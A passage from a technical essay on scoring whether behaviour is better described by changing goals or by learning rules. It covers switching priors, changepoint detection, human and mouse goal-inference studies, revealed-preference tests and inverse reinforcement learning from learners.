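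Koolen and de Rooij construct a prior whose switching rates fall slightly faster, so that their sum is finite. In its simplest version, the probability of never switching is 1/e, about 0.37, so the penalty for an unchanging record is one nat, however long the record is. The penalty for a switch at step s is up to about 2 ln ln s nats higher than before. Over a million steps, the faster fall reduces the total penalty by 12.8 nats before any switches are counted and adds about 5 nats for each late switch, so by these bounds it is better only when there are at most two late switches.

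The switch distribution can also settle on one model. Van Erven and colleagues prove that if one model on the list is true, the switch distribution's posterior converges on it with probability 1, under technical conditions that include a suitable prior on the number of switches. The method still adapts quickly. In one of their examples, the best number of bars in a histogram grows with the amount of data, and the switch distribution learns at the best possible rate up to a constant factor. They expect ordinary Bayesian averaging to learn more slowly because it has to catch up each time a finer histogram becomes the better one.

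Each time a system returns to an old goal, all the priors so far add another ln k to the penalty. Koolen and de Rooij describe a method called Mixing Past Posteriors, in which the observer shifts weight back toward hypotheses that did well earlier. The penalty for naming hypotheses then grows with the number of different hypotheses in use rather than with the number of segments. For a system that alternates between two goals out of 1,000 over 20 segments, this part of the penalty falls from about 138 nats to something on the order of 14.

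### Starting the description afresh

So far, the observer has needed a list of hypotheses to switch between. This works for four goals but not for the 3 × 10^14 tables of the gridworld's device class. The observer can instead keep one adaptive model, such as the device mixture, and restart it from scratch at each changepoint, averaging over where the restarts could occur.

*Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) does this by tracking the run length, the time since the last changepoint. At each step, the run length either grows by one or drops to zero. The observer keeps a probability for every possible run length, together with a copy of the model trained only on the data since that changepoint. If changes occur every λ steps on average, regardless of when the last one occurred, the chance of a drop is 1/λ at each step. Adams and MacKay used λ = 250 for 4,050 measurements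 taken while drilling a well. At that setting, a change adds 5.5 nats to the negative log probability of a sequence of changepoints, and a step without one adds 0.004. The most probable run length dropped to zero where the measurements jumped, as they do when the drill enters a new layer of rock.

The number of possible run lengths grows with the record, so the exact method takes time proportional to T². Adams and MacKay suggest dropping the least likely run lengths, for instance those with a total probability below 0.0001. This reduces the average work per step to roughly the order of the typical run length, but doesn't improve the worst case. *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013) instead uses a resampling scheme by Fearnhead and Liu, which strictly limits memory use.

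Veness, White and colleagues (2012), in *Partition Tree Weighting*, save time by restricting where the breaks can fall. The observer treats the record as a block whose length is a power of two. With probability one half the block is a single segment, and otherwise it splits in the middle and the same choice applies to each half. If P(block) is the probability that the restarted model gives a block, then

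W(block) = ½ P(block) + ½ W(first half) × W(second half)

Computing this takes time proportional to T log T and memory proportional to log T. The number of bits needed to encode a change depends on its position. In a 32-step block, a break after step 16 needs one split and takes 3 bits. A break after step 10 requires five segments (1–8, 9–10, 11–12, 13–16 and 17–32), which take 9 bits, and the model restarts in each one.

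Veness and colleagues tested Partition Tree Weighting on artificial binary sequences and averaged the results over 50 runs. It clearly gave the shortest codes when the sequences had few segments, but a method that took at least five times as long was slightly better when there were many segments. Veness and colleagues also argue that their prior is better than Fixed Share at keeping changepoints from clustering too tightly.

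The table compares the costs, leaving out the fit of the hypotheses themselves.

| Method | Cost of a change | Running time | Changes it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed Share | ln(1/α) + ln k nats, plus a charge for every quiet step | k × T | Regular switches between listed hypotheses |
| Falling rate | ln s + ln k nats, plus ln T once | k × T | Few switches, at an unknown rate |
| Partition Tree Weighting | at most (2 + log₂ k)(log₂ T + 1) bits per segment, with log₂ T rounded up, for k listed hypotheses | T log T | Few, well-spaced changes |
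| Online changepoint detection | ln λ nats, plus relearning the model | T², or less with trimming | Abrupt changes to unrelated behaviour |

For the earlier record of 1,000 steps with three segments and four hypotheses, the guarantee for Partition Tree Weighting is 132 bits (91 nats), compared with 25 nats for the falling rate. The difference is large because the Partition Tree Weighting bound allows for badly placed breaks.

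Restarting also assumes that the old behaviour is no guide to the new. Adams and MacKay make this explicit by treating the parameters before and after a changepoint as independent. For a partly rewritten device, this assumption makes the code much longer. If an edit switches the triangle's moves in some context from up to right after ten visits, as in the earlier example, a restart shortens the code by 8.3 nats. In a context where the triangle moves up all twenty times, the restart lengthens the code from 7.5 to 11.3 nats. If the edit affects one context out of ten, the restart removes 8.3 nats in that context and adds about 34 across the other nine, and the observer must also encode the changepoint. The observer would do better to ignore the edit or to track changes separately in each context.

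### Gradual learning

Many learners change gradually. Suppose a system's chance of making the best move rises steadily from 25% to 95% over 1,000 steps. A description that uses a single error rate for the whole record is 92 nats longer than one that follows the ramp exactly. Cutting the record into two equal pieces reduces this misfit to 26 nats, three pieces to 12 and four to about 7. Under the falling rate, each cut adds about 10 nats, including the choice of one of 50 new error rates. Three pieces therefore give the smallest total excess, 32 nats, for a change that one straight line describes. The changepoints fall where a staircase best fits the slope and do not correspond to any event in the system.

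With a longer record, the observer can use more pieces in the staircase, but the excess also grows. If the same ramp takes 10,000 steps, the best code has about six pieces and an excess of roughly 90 nats.

Koolen and de Rooij offer a partial remedy for such drift. They arrange the hypotheses in a line, for instance by error rate, and allow a move at every step, with small moves more likely than large ones. The extra code length then depends on d, the total distance travelled along the line. If the rate of drift falls over time, it is at most (d + 2) ln(T + 1). On a grid of 50 error rates the ramp covers about 34 places, and even with the best constant rate of drift the corresponding bound is about 170 nats, far above the extra code length for the three-piece staircase. The actual code is shorter than the bound because many neighbouring paths fit almost equally well and their probabilities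 add up. On a coarser grid the distance is smaller, but the fit is worse.

Smoother priors also leave out what causes the change. In all the priors worked through above, the chance of a switch depends on the time or the run length, not on what the system has just experienced. A rat that has just found food in the left arm is more likely to change its route than one that has found nothing, but these codes use the same number of bits to encode the change in both cases.

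## Switching goals in people, animals and a simulated world

A switching prior is worth using only if behaviour is easier to describe when goals can change. Psychologists, neuroscientists and economists have compared fixed-goal and changing-goal descriptions of maze paths, animal recordings and shopping records. Most of them assume that the system has goals. Only Orseau and colleagues also score a description without goals and treat the difference in scores as evidence about agency.

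### Three explanations of a sudden turn

A woman walking down a street stops, turns and runs the other way. She may be moving erratically towards a single destination, may have changed her mind, or may have finished one errand and started another. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) turn each explanation into a probabilistic model and test which model best predicts how people interpret such behaviour.

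All the models share the same account of planning. An agent moves through a grid with walls, and each step carries a penalty proportional to its length, so the best route is the shortest. The probability of a move is proportional to e^(β × value), where the value is minus the expected total penalty for reaching the goal by way of that move. The lower β is, the noisier the agent's choices. The best move is 7.4 times as probable as a move that makes the route one unit longer when β = 2, but only 1.6 times as probable when β = 0.5.

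In the fixed-goal model, the agent keeps one goal until it reaches it. In the changing-goal model, the goal can change after each move, with probability γ. The subgoal model keeps the final goal fixed but allows the agent to want to visit another square on the way. Baker and colleagues add a simple heuristic that assumes the agent wants whatever it last moved towards. They implement it as the changing-goal model with γ = 1, so earlier moves have no influence on the inferred goal.

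In the first experiment, 16 participants watched animations of small circles moving around a grid of 17 by 9 squares with three marked goals. They were told to think of the circles as intelligent aliens. Each animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was.

The most informative animations showed a wall with a gap in it. An alien that wanted goal B would have taken the shortcut through the gap, so when it went around the wall instead, participants rated goal A nearly twice as likely as B. The heuristic did not predict this because the latest moves suited both goals equally well. If the alien then moved clearly towards B, participants switched to B at once, while the fixed-goal model still rated A as more likely. Only the changing-goal model matched both judgements well.

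In the second experiment, 16 participants saw a whole path and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In the third, 23 participants saw up to four paths by the same alien and predicted its route from a new starting point. The table gives each model's correlation with the participants' judgements and its code length for the paths. The code length is the negative of the log marginal likelihood that Baker and colleagues report, which is assumed here to be a natural logarithm.

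| Model | Correlation, exp. 1 | Exp. 2 | Exp. 3 | Code length, exp. 1 | Exp. 2 | Exp. 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 | 773.6 | 1118.5 | 457.2 |
| Changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 | 641.9 | 832.4 | 294.3 |
| Subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 | 651.6 | 860.1 | 236.5 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 | 778.5 | 1068.1 | 391.5 |

In every experiment, the model with the shortest code for the paths also best predicts the participants' judgments. Baker and colleagues conclude that people choose a type of goal much as an ideal learner would, by how well it explains everything they have seen.

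The models differ far more in code length than in correlation with people's ratings. In the first experiment, the heuristic, which lets goals change freely at every step, predicts the ratings almost as well as the changing-goal model. But its code for the paths is 137 nats longer, and slightly longer than the fixed-goal model's code. The changing-goal model's advantage comes from assuming that goals usually persist, and it fits the participants' ratings best with γ = 0.25.

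The second experiment is weaker evidence than its correlations suggest. The fixed-goal and subgoal models must give the same answer at every point of a path, so they were unlikely to fit the participants' answers well once those answers varied. Baker and colleagues also acknowledge that the question may have encouraged people to think of changing goals. The best-fitting γ rose to 0.65.

In the third experiment, when an alien's paths from several starting points all detoured through the same square, participants expected it to detour there again. The changing-goal model treats each detour as a change of goal and so predicts further arbitrary changes. The subgoal model describes the same record with one richer, fixed goal, and its code is 58 nats shorter. A turn in a path is therefore not enough to show that the goal changed, and an observer may need several paths to decide.

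These results come from people judging paths that Baker and colleagues designed, some to include abrupt turns, so the code lengths do not measure how often people or animals change their goals.

### A gridworld walk with a change of goal

Orseau and colleagues included a change of goal in one of their gridworld walks. The triangle heads for one balloon, turns away before reaching it and goes to the green one. They call the first balloon magenta in one sentence and blue in another, but their account of the walk fits blue. The table compares the two agent descriptions with the same device description, in nats.

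| Agent description | Agent | Device | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One goal throughout | 92.14 | 64.49 | −27.66 |
| Goal can change | 30.30 | 64.49 | +34.18 |

The odds are about a trillion to one in favor of the device with a single goal, but about 700 trillion to one in favor of the agent with the switching prior. The recorded moves and the device's code length are the same in both cases, so the reversal comes entirely from the agent description, which is 61.8 nats shorter when the goal is allowed to change.

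In a record of up to 100 steps, the falling switching rate adds only 12 nats at most to name two of the four goals, place one switch and allow for switches that never happen. If the observer assumes a single goal instead, most moves either before or after the switch count as errors, whichever goal the observer chooses.

The posterior over goals shows what the observer could infer at each step. From step 3 to step 19, the triangle seems to be heading anywhere except to the magenta balloon. This becomes clearer when it enters a corridor at step 10, but the posterior still does not single out one of the other three goals. When several goals share the same best move, that move is equally probable under each of them, so seeing it does not help the observer distinguish them. When the triangle later turns away from the blue balloon, the posterior becomes uncertain again, and it settles on green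 only after the triangle has entered the middle corridor. An observer can therefore tell that the triangle has dropped a goal some time before the new goal is clear.

Orseau and colleagues do not explain why the switching prior works badly with their average over all error rates ε. A likely reason is that the average estimates a separate error rate for each goal from the whole record. Suppose the triangle makes 20 moves towards blue, of which 5 happen to be best for green as well. The average then gives the next move towards green a probability of (5 + 1)/(20 + 2), or 0.27. If the triangle now makes ten perfect moves towards green, encoding them takes 9.6 nats, because the estimated error rate for green starts high after the moves towards blue and falls only gradually.

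A fixed ε avoids this problem. At ε = 1/49, one of the 50 evenly spaced values that Orseau and colleagues use instead, the same ten moves take 0.2 nats. Choosing among the 50 values adds at most ln 50, or 3.9 nats, and the calculation takes about 50 times as long. Orseau and colleagues warn that this grid may be too coarse for records longer than a few hundred steps.

The walk shows that a fixed-goal test can assign high confidence to the wrong answer when a competent system changes its goal. It is weaker evidence of how often this happens, because the experimenters steered the triangle. They also let only the agent side switch, while the device remained one fixed table.

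### Mice in a labyrinth

Animal studies record behaviour that nobody designed. Their main tool is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed actions. The standard form assumes that one reward function applies to the whole recording. This assumption fits poorly when the animal's goal changes, as when a thirsty mouse drinks and then goes home.

Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, model a reward that changes over time. They combine several maps, each giving a reward to every place in the maze, using weights that vary smoothly. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) also recovers time-varying rewards from reusable patterns of behaviour.

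Other researchers expect goals to change abruptly. The method in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) divides a recording into segments and infers a separate reward function for each. Its results on several animal datasets suggest that a step function describes changes of intention better than a smooth curve. In this method, the chance of a switch depends only on the current intention, much as in the simplest switching priors.

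*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces SWIRL, a model in which an animal's location also affects its chance of switching goals. A mouse that is still near the water port has probably just drunk and is likely to look for something else, while a mouse far from it may be getting thirsty again. The reward can also depend on the last few places visited. Ke and colleagues report that SWIRL did better than models without this dependence on history, in a simulation and on two animal datasets.

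Including more history quickly increases the computation SWIRL needs, because it treats each sequence of recent places as a separate state. In a labyrinth with 127 places, a history of two places requires 127², or 16,129, states. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) introduces PRISM, which replaces the fixed window with a small recurrent neural network. The network summarises the history so far and gives a probability for each intention at every step.

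Sheng et al. tested PRISM on a recording of ten mice, kept short of water, exploring a 127-node labyrinth in darkness for seven hours. One end node supplied water, at most once every 90 seconds. Ashwood et al. and Ke et al. had used the same recording. Like Ke et al., Sheng et al. cut it into 238 trajectories of 500 steps. They fitted each model to four fifths of the trajectories and scored its predictions on the rest, repeating this until each trajectory had been used once for testing.

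PRISM's held-out log-likelihood was −0.65, compared with −0.73 for SWIRL. If these are averages per step, as their size suggests, the difference is 0.08 nats per step, or 40 nats over a trajectory. PRISM also scored higher than two methods that assume a fixed reward. Held-out scores protect against models that memorise their training data. But they measure the code length for an observer who has already learned the reward maps from other trajectories, so they leave out the code length needed to learn those maps.

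The three inferred intentions are easy to interpret from their most probable moves, which lead to the water port in one, back to the entrance in another, and across the outer parts of the maze in the third. The boundaries between segments line up with visits to the water port and the entrance, which supports this interpretation. However, the boundaries are neat partly because Sheng and colleagues penalised rapid changes of intention when they trained the network on the mouse data.

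They also built a simulation in which they knew the cause of each switch. An agent in a 5-by-5 grid heads for a goal, and a hidden counter c records how many barriers it meets. The agent gives up and returns to the start with probability 0.15c, capped at 0.9. After three barriers, an observer who knows this rule needs 0.80 nats to encode a switch, while one who assumes a constant switching rate of 5% needs 3.00. PRISM's posterior followed the counter, and PRISM had the highest held-out score, but the earlier method without memory scored nearly as high. Knowing why a goal changes may therefore improve the description much less than allowing the goal to change at all.

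In this simulation, one fixed-reward method recovered the values of the main goal more accurately than PRISM, with an average error of 2.06 against 2.40, although Sheng and colleagues write that PRISM had the lowest error for both intentions. The same method did worse on the rarer intention of giving up, with an error of 6.74 against PRISM's 5.60. A single goal can therefore summarize a system's usual behavior well and still miss what it does the rest of the time.

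It is less clear how many goals the observer should allow. In the labyrinth, the held-out score levels off at about four intentions, and Sheng and colleagues use three. They also applied PRISM to video of a robot arm, after sorting the images into 2,048 states and the movements into 32 actions. There the score rose from −1.81 with two intentions to −0.82 with six, without levelling off. Likelihood alone would have favoured more intentions, but they report four, which they label approaching or departing, grasping, carrying and idling. They chose four because with five or more the segments became too short to interpret and began to capture passing adjustments of the gripper. As the segments shrink, each "goal" explains only a few movements, and the description starts to resemble a list of reactions.

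Sheng and colleagues conclude that discrete changes of intention occur in both biological and artificial agents. The robot data do not support this conclusion for artificial agents, because people controlled the arm remotely. Any intentions in the recording more plausibly belong to the operators.

The mouse recording comes from *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* (Rosenberg et al., 2021). The results are also complicated by PRISM's assumption that each action is approximately optimal for the current reward, given how moves work in the maze. A mouse that wants water but has not yet found it does not fit the water-seeking intention, so the model may class its behaviour as exploration. When the mouse later runs straight to the port, the model would infer a change of goal, although the mouse may only have learned where the water is.

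### Tastes that change between purchases

Economists face a similar problem with shopping records, and use revealed-preference tests to check whether any single utility function could explain what someone bought at different prices. In the simplest case, a buyer fails the test by choosing bundle X when Y is cheaper and, on another occasion, Y when X is cheaper, because each choice implies that the more expensive bundle was worth more to the buyer.

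Suppose a pack of tobacco costs £2 and a meal £1 in the first year, and the prices swap in the second. In the first year, someone buys four packs and two meals for £10, although two packs and four meals would have cost £8. In the second year, they buy two packs and four meals for £10, although four packs and two meals would have cost £8. No fixed utility function in which more is always better can explain both purchases.

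Adams, Blundell, Browning and Crawford propose computing the smallest change in tastes that makes such a record rational. In this example, suppose money left over is worth its face value and only the taste for tobacco can change. The first bundle must have been worth at least £2 more than the second in the first year and at least £2 less in the next. That is a fall of at least £4 over two packs, so the value of a pack must have fallen by at least £2.

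The size of this change plays a role similar to the penalty in a switching prior. If tastes could change without limit from one purchase to the next, almost any record would count as rational, so the question is how large a change the record requires. Aprem and Krishnamurthy also look for the point at which a utility function changed. But the smallest taste change is an amount of value rather than a probability, so an observer can't subtract it from a device's code length without also modelling how likely such changes are.

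### Where the device is missing

The economic tests compare a buyer with stable tastes to one whose tastes change, and neither is a device. A simple habit, such as spending most of the budget on whatever is more expensive, would also produce the purchases in the example. Baker and colleagues also assumed an agent, telling their participants that the moving circles were intelligent. Even their heuristic, which uses only the latest move, assigns the circle a goal at every step.

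Baker and colleagues outline a broader comparison, in which an observer would first choose among models of intentional agents, inanimate objects, and living things that move without intentions, and then look for the best explanation within the chosen type. A system that fits neither a goal nor a mechanical rule could fall into the third group, an option that the two-way agent-device test lacks. They describe this comparison as work in progress and report no results from it.

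Neuroscientists already use models that come close to a switching device. These models divide an animal's behaviour into segments and predict its movements within each segment from the movements just before, without reference to a goal. Ke and colleagues accept such models for segments of a few seconds, such as grooming or sniffing, but argue that longer segments reflect decisions and require a reward function. They present SWIRL as a generalisation of these models, but that relationship does not settle whether SWIRL or one of the earlier models gives the shorter description of a particular animal.

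The mouse labyrinth would be a good place to test this. Two of the three intentions have obvious targets, but exploration has none, and its inferred policy favors any particular move less strongly. A rule such as "at each junction, prefer the branch not taken last time" might describe the exploration segments just as well. The same mouse could then count as an agent while heading for water and as a device while exploring.

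## Third view: describe the goal together with the way the system learns

On the third view, the observer scores a single hypothesis of the form "this goal, pursued by this learning rule". For example, a mouse in a labyrinth moves poorly at first, then runs straight to the water once it has found it. The learning rule predicts both the poor early moves and the later improvement, so the observer doesn't have to encode a change between them, whereas a switching code has to encode a change of goal or of error rate.

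This extends an older argument for describing behaviour by goals. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell wrote in 2000 that a reward function "often provides a much more parsimonious description of behavior" than a policy (quoted in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). The description can be shorter because a reward function specifies only what is worth having, not what to do in every situation. A learner has a new policy after every update, so one goal and one learning rule can replace a series of policies.

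Mistakes also become more informative. If the system is learning, its behaviour after a wrong turn depends on whether the turn was rewarded, so the observer can use that later behaviour to infer the goal. In an epsilon-greedy description, a wrong turn is just another exception.

### Scoring the pair

Let u be a goal and L a learning rule. At each step t, the observer applies L to the goal and the history so far, which gives a probability π_t for every possible action. The probability of the record is the product over the steps:

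P(actions | inputs, u, L) = π₁(a₁) × π₂(a₂) × … × π_T(a_T)

To turn this into an agent hypothesis for the test, the observer adds the code lengths of the goal and the rule, which come from their prior weights:

total code length = −ln w(u) − ln w(L) − Σ ln π_t(a_t)

The weight w(L) also covers the learning rule's settings, such as its learning rate. Averaging over all pairs of a goal u and a learning rule L gives a new agent mixture, A = Σ w(u) w(L) P(actions | inputs, u, L), and Bayes' rule applies as before. As in the first view, each pair is one function of the history, but here the description must include a goal.

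A learner responds to rewards, which the observer often cannot see. If the goal fixes the reward for every action, the observer can work out the missing rewards. If rewards are partly random, the observer has to average over all the reward sequences the system might have received. With two possible rewards per step, a record of 50 steps has 2^50 (about 10^15) such sequences, so the observer needs an approximation or a learning rule for which the average simplifies.

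When learning is gradual, describing the learning rule can greatly reduce the excess. In the earlier example of a steady ramp in skill, the best staircase of fixed error rates had an excess of 32 nats. If a learning rule produces that ramp at one of 50 possible learning rates, naming the rate takes only 3.9 nats.

### Seven choices between two arms

A small example shows the calculation. A learner repeatedly chooses between two arms, A and B, as on a pair of slot machines. Its preference x is the logarithm of P(A)/P(B), so that

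P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

This is the two-armed case of a softmax policy. The learner's preference x starts at 0 (even odds), and the learning rate is 1. When the chosen arm gives a reward, the preference moves toward that arm by 1 minus the probability the learner had of choosing it. Otherwise the preference stays the same.

The record is B, A, A, B, A, A, A. The observer compares the goal "only A pays" with the goal "only B pays".

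| Step | Choice | Probability if only A pays | Nats | Probability if only B pays | Nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | 0.500 | 0.69 | 0.500 | 0.69 |
| 2 | A | 0.500 | 0.69 | 0.378 | 0.97 |
| 3 | A | 0.622 | 0.47 | 0.378 | 0.97 |
| 4 | B | 0.294 | 1.23 | 0.622 | 0.47 |
| 5 | A | 0.706 | 0.35 | 0.294 | 1.23 |
| 6 | A | 0.763 | 0.27 | 0.294 | 1.23 |
| 7 | A | 0.803 | 0.22 | 0.294 | 1.23 |
| Total | | | 3.92 | | 6.79 |

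If only A is rewarded, for example, the first choice of A raises x from 0 to 0.5, and the probability of A becomes 0.622. A fair coin has a log loss of 4.85 nats on the record, so the learner rewarded for A describes it best. The two goals differ by 2.87 nats, or odds of about 18 to 1 in favor of A.

The first choice of B has probability one half under both goals, so by itself it doesn't help tell them apart. The evidence comes at step 2, when the learner switches from B to A. It would have been less likely to switch if B had just produced a reward.

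The gridworld test's epsilon-greedy agent, which knows from the start which arm pays, does worse. Averaged over all error rates, it needs 5.12 nats for either goal. With only two arms, an agent that is usually wrong counts as much in that average as one that is usually right, so the average cannot distinguish the goals. The order of the choices also has no effect on this agent's result, though it does affect the learner's. If only A pays, the learner needs 5.23 nats for the same choices in reverse, which is worse than a fair coin, because it would then be drifting away from the arm that pays.

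Seven choices are still too few to tell whether the system is an agent. Averaging over the two goals raises the learner's code length to 4.56 nats, so the log odds of the learner over a fair coin are only 0.29 and the probability of "agent" is 0.57. This assumes the observer already knows the learning rule and its rate. Having to choose among ten equally likely rates could add as much as 2.30 nats and make the coin more probable than the learner.

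If the learner then chooses A ten more times, those choices add 1.13 nats, compared with 6.93 for the coin. The learner's total is 5.74 nats with a known rate, or at most 8.05 with the rate included, while the coin's is 11.78. However, the total for a device that chooses A with some unknown fixed probability is 7.80 nats. The learner's total is clearly lower than this device's only if the observer has independent reasons to assume the learner's rate.

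### The assistive bandit

In a bandit problem, someone chooses repeatedly among options, called arms, with unknown payoffs. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies how a robot could help a person who is still learning which arm is best. In each round, the person suggests an arm, the robot decides which arm to pull, and the person sees the reward. The robot sees only the suggestions and the pulls, so it has to infer the rewards from how the person learns.

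They first tested inference without any assistance, which they call the inverse bandit problem. Five simulated strategies played a bandit with four arms, each giving a reward of 1 or 0 with its own unknown probability. The researchers computed how much posterior density an observer would place on the true probabilities after only five choices. The observer assumed either the player's correct learning rule or that the player already knew the best arm and sometimes chose another by mistake. Since the prior is uniform, a log density of zero means that the observer has learned nothing about the true probabilities. If the logarithms are natural, the log density also measures, in nats, how much better the true probabilities describe the record of play than the average over all possible probabilities does.

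The last two columns of the table show how much a robot trained on each assumption changed the player's total reward over 50 rounds.

| Player's strategy | Log density, correct rule | Log density, "knows the best arm" | Reward change, correct rule | Reward change, "knows the best arm" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy learner | 0.49 | −0.23 | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 0.95 | 0.13 | +3.75 | −1.97 |
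| Thompson sampling | 0.02 | −0.23 | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit | 0.03 | −0.30 | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index | 0.94 | 0.20 | −0.71 | −1.50 |

For three of the five strategies, observers who ignore learning end up further from the truth than they were before seeing any choices. Chan and colleagues prove that the error can also sustain itself when a player always picks the arm with the best average so far and a robot helps by pulling the arm the player has suggested most often. In a bandit with one known arm and one unknown arm, an unlucky start can lead both the player and the robot to settle on the known arm and never try the unknown one again.

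A player who learns poorly can reveal more to the robot than one who learns well. A win-stay-lose-shift player repeats an arm that has just given a reward and otherwise switches to another at random. Without help, this strategy keeps losing reward at a constant rate. But every suggestion reveals whether the previous pull gave a reward, so the robot knows as much as if it had seen the rewards. With assistance, the strategy's regret (the reward lost compared with always pulling the best arm) was 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted strategy. Across variants of the strategies, regret with assistance was lower when the first five choices carried more information about the best arm (a correlation of −0.82).

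Win-stay-lose-shift also makes the sum over unseen rewards easy. In the record B, A, A, B, A, A, A, each stay implies a payment and each switch implies none. If A pays with probability a and B with probability b, the record has probability ½ × a³(1 − a)(1 − b)². Averaging over all values of a and b gives 1/120, or 4.79 nats. Under this rule, A cannot pay every time, because the player leaves it after step 3. The softmax learner fits the same record well with an arm that always pays, so the inferred goal depends on the assumed rule.

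Assuming the wrong learning rule can do harm. A robot that assumed Thompson sampling reduced the epsilon-greedy learner's reward by 2.18. But a robot that assumed epsilon-greedy learning helped all four strategies that had room to improve, so some assumptions work across more strategies than others. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that they used simple simulated strategies instead of real people, whose learning rules nobody knows exactly.

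### Recovering a reward from successive policies

Unlike bandits, mazes and board games have situations that change. In *Learning from a Learner* (2019), Jacq, Geist and colleagues imagine someone who does not speak the players' language and works out the rules of a board game by watching a beginner improve. Earlier inverse reinforcement learning methods assumed that the player was already an expert. Jacq and colleagues argue that a beginner can be more informative, because the mistakes a beginner later corrects show what to avoid.

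They assume that the learner makes soft policy improvements. In each situation s, the learner works out the value Q(s, a) of taking action a now and then continuing with its current policy π₁. This value includes a bonus for keeping the policy random. The learner then adopts a new policy π₂, in which better actions are more likely:

π₂(a | s) ∝ e^(Q(s, a)/τ)

The constant τ determines how random the policy stays. Taking logarithms recovers Q from π₂, apart from a term that depends only on the situation. But Q combines the immediate reward with everything that follows, so the observer still has to separate the two. Jacq and colleagues prove that the following reward explains the update:

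r(s, a) = τ ln π₂(a | s) + τγ × E[KL(π₁ ‖ π₂)]

Here γ is the discount factor and KL is the divergence between the old and new policies, averaged over the situations that could come next. If there is only one situation, the second term is the same for every action. If τ = 0.3 and the new policy chooses A 90% of the time, the reward for A must exceed the reward for B by 0.3 × ln 9, or about 0.66.

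The solution is unique only up to shaping, which adds a bonus for the current situation and subtracts the discounted bonus for the next one. Shaping changes the rewards but not which policy is best.

In a small gridworld, the observer recovered the goal from one step of learning. The researchers gave it two exact policies, a completely random one and its first improvement, which scored −19.7 and 0.72. A new agent trained on the recovered reward scored 5.68, the maximum.

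Real observers have to estimate the policies from the actions they see. Jacq and colleagues' algorithm fits a policy to each batch of behaviour, estimates the divergence between successive policies, and searches for a single reward that explains all the updates, with separate shaping for each update. They tested it on 1,000 state-action pairs per update. The observer always assumed soft policy improvement with τ = 0.7, although the learners that used τ had it set to 0.3.

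| How the learner improved | Updates observed | Learner's best score | Observer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft policy improvement | 3 | 4.18 | 4.68 |
| Soft value iteration | 20 | 3.59 | 4.73 |
| Q-learning | 50 | 3.99 | 3.65 |
| Random steps toward the best policy | 10 | 1.76 | 3.95 |

The last row is surprising because that "learner" did not learn from rewards; the researchers generated its policies by mixing the random policy with the optimal one. An observer can therefore infer a useful goal while assuming the wrong learning rule, provided that behaviour improves. A code length would penalise the wrong rule, but Jacq and colleagues measured only how well agents performed with the recovered reward.

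Jacq and colleagues also tried four simulated robots, rescaling the scores so that the learner's first observed policy scored 0 and its last scored 1. An observer trained on the recovered reward scored 1.54 with a reaching arm, 1.40 with a running robot and 1.53 with a four-legged one. The observer started from a copy of the learner's last behaviour and had more training, so scores above 1 are unsurprising. But further training on a badly wrong reward should have made the copy worse, as it did for the hopping robot, which scored −0.99. The researchers suggest that this robot fell over so often early on that the algorithm inferred a reward for lying on the ground.

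### Inferring the goal from the direction of updates

Learners do not always improve from one update to the next. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, assume only that the learner changes its policy parameters θ in the direction that would increase expected reward for a small enough step. A step that is too large can make performance worse. They describe the reward as a weighted sum of known features, such as the types of terrain in a grid, and the observer has to find the weights ω. Each update then has the form

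θ_{t+1} = θ_t + η_t × G_t × ω

where η_t is the learning rate and the matrix G_t gives the effect of a small parameter change on how often the learner encounters each feature. If the observer knows the parameters, the learning rates and G_t, this is an ordinary least-squares problem. The best weights are those that minimise the total squared difference between the observed and predicted updates.

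For the two-armed softmax policy, such a fit can identify only the difference between the two rewards. Raising x by a small amount increases the chance of choosing A by P(A) × P(B) times that amount, and reduces the chance of choosing B equally. At even odds, this product is 0.25, so with a learning rate of 1, an update of 0.25 means that A is worth 1 more than B. Adding 10 to both rewards would produce the same update. The closed-form solution of Ramponi and colleagues needs features whose effects on the updates can be separated. When the effects can't be separated, the researchers add a penalty on large weights.

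For the case where only behaviour is visible, Ramponi and colleagues write down the likelihood that the third view requires. Its unknowns are the first policy, the reward weights and the learning rates, and the update rule generates every later policy from these. With 100 policy parameters, five reward weights and ten updates, that is 115 numbers, whereas describing the eleven policies separately would take 1,100. The researchers found this likelihood impractical to maximise because it requires differentiating through every earlier update. Their algorithm, LOGEL, instead estimates each policy separately and then fits the reward weights and learning rates to the differences between them, so it recovers a goal without computing the short description that motivates the method.

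In a gridworld with five types of region and known policy parameters, the observer could recover the weights from one update if it had enough behaviour to estimate G_t well. With only five short trajectories per update, it needed several updates. When Ramponi and colleagues also had to estimate the policies, LOGEL recovered the weights for four kinds of learner, two of which used the soft updates assumed by Jacq and colleagues' earlier method. That method failed on the gradient learner and needed more updates than LOGEL for two of the others.

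LOGEL also found a good reward for the hopping robot, where the earlier method failed again. The comparison is not quite even, because LOGEL only had to weight two features that the researchers supplied (the distance moved and the size of the action), while the earlier method had to learn the reward with a neural network. Choosing good features specifies part of the goal in advance, so an agent-device test would have to include that choice in the agent's code length.

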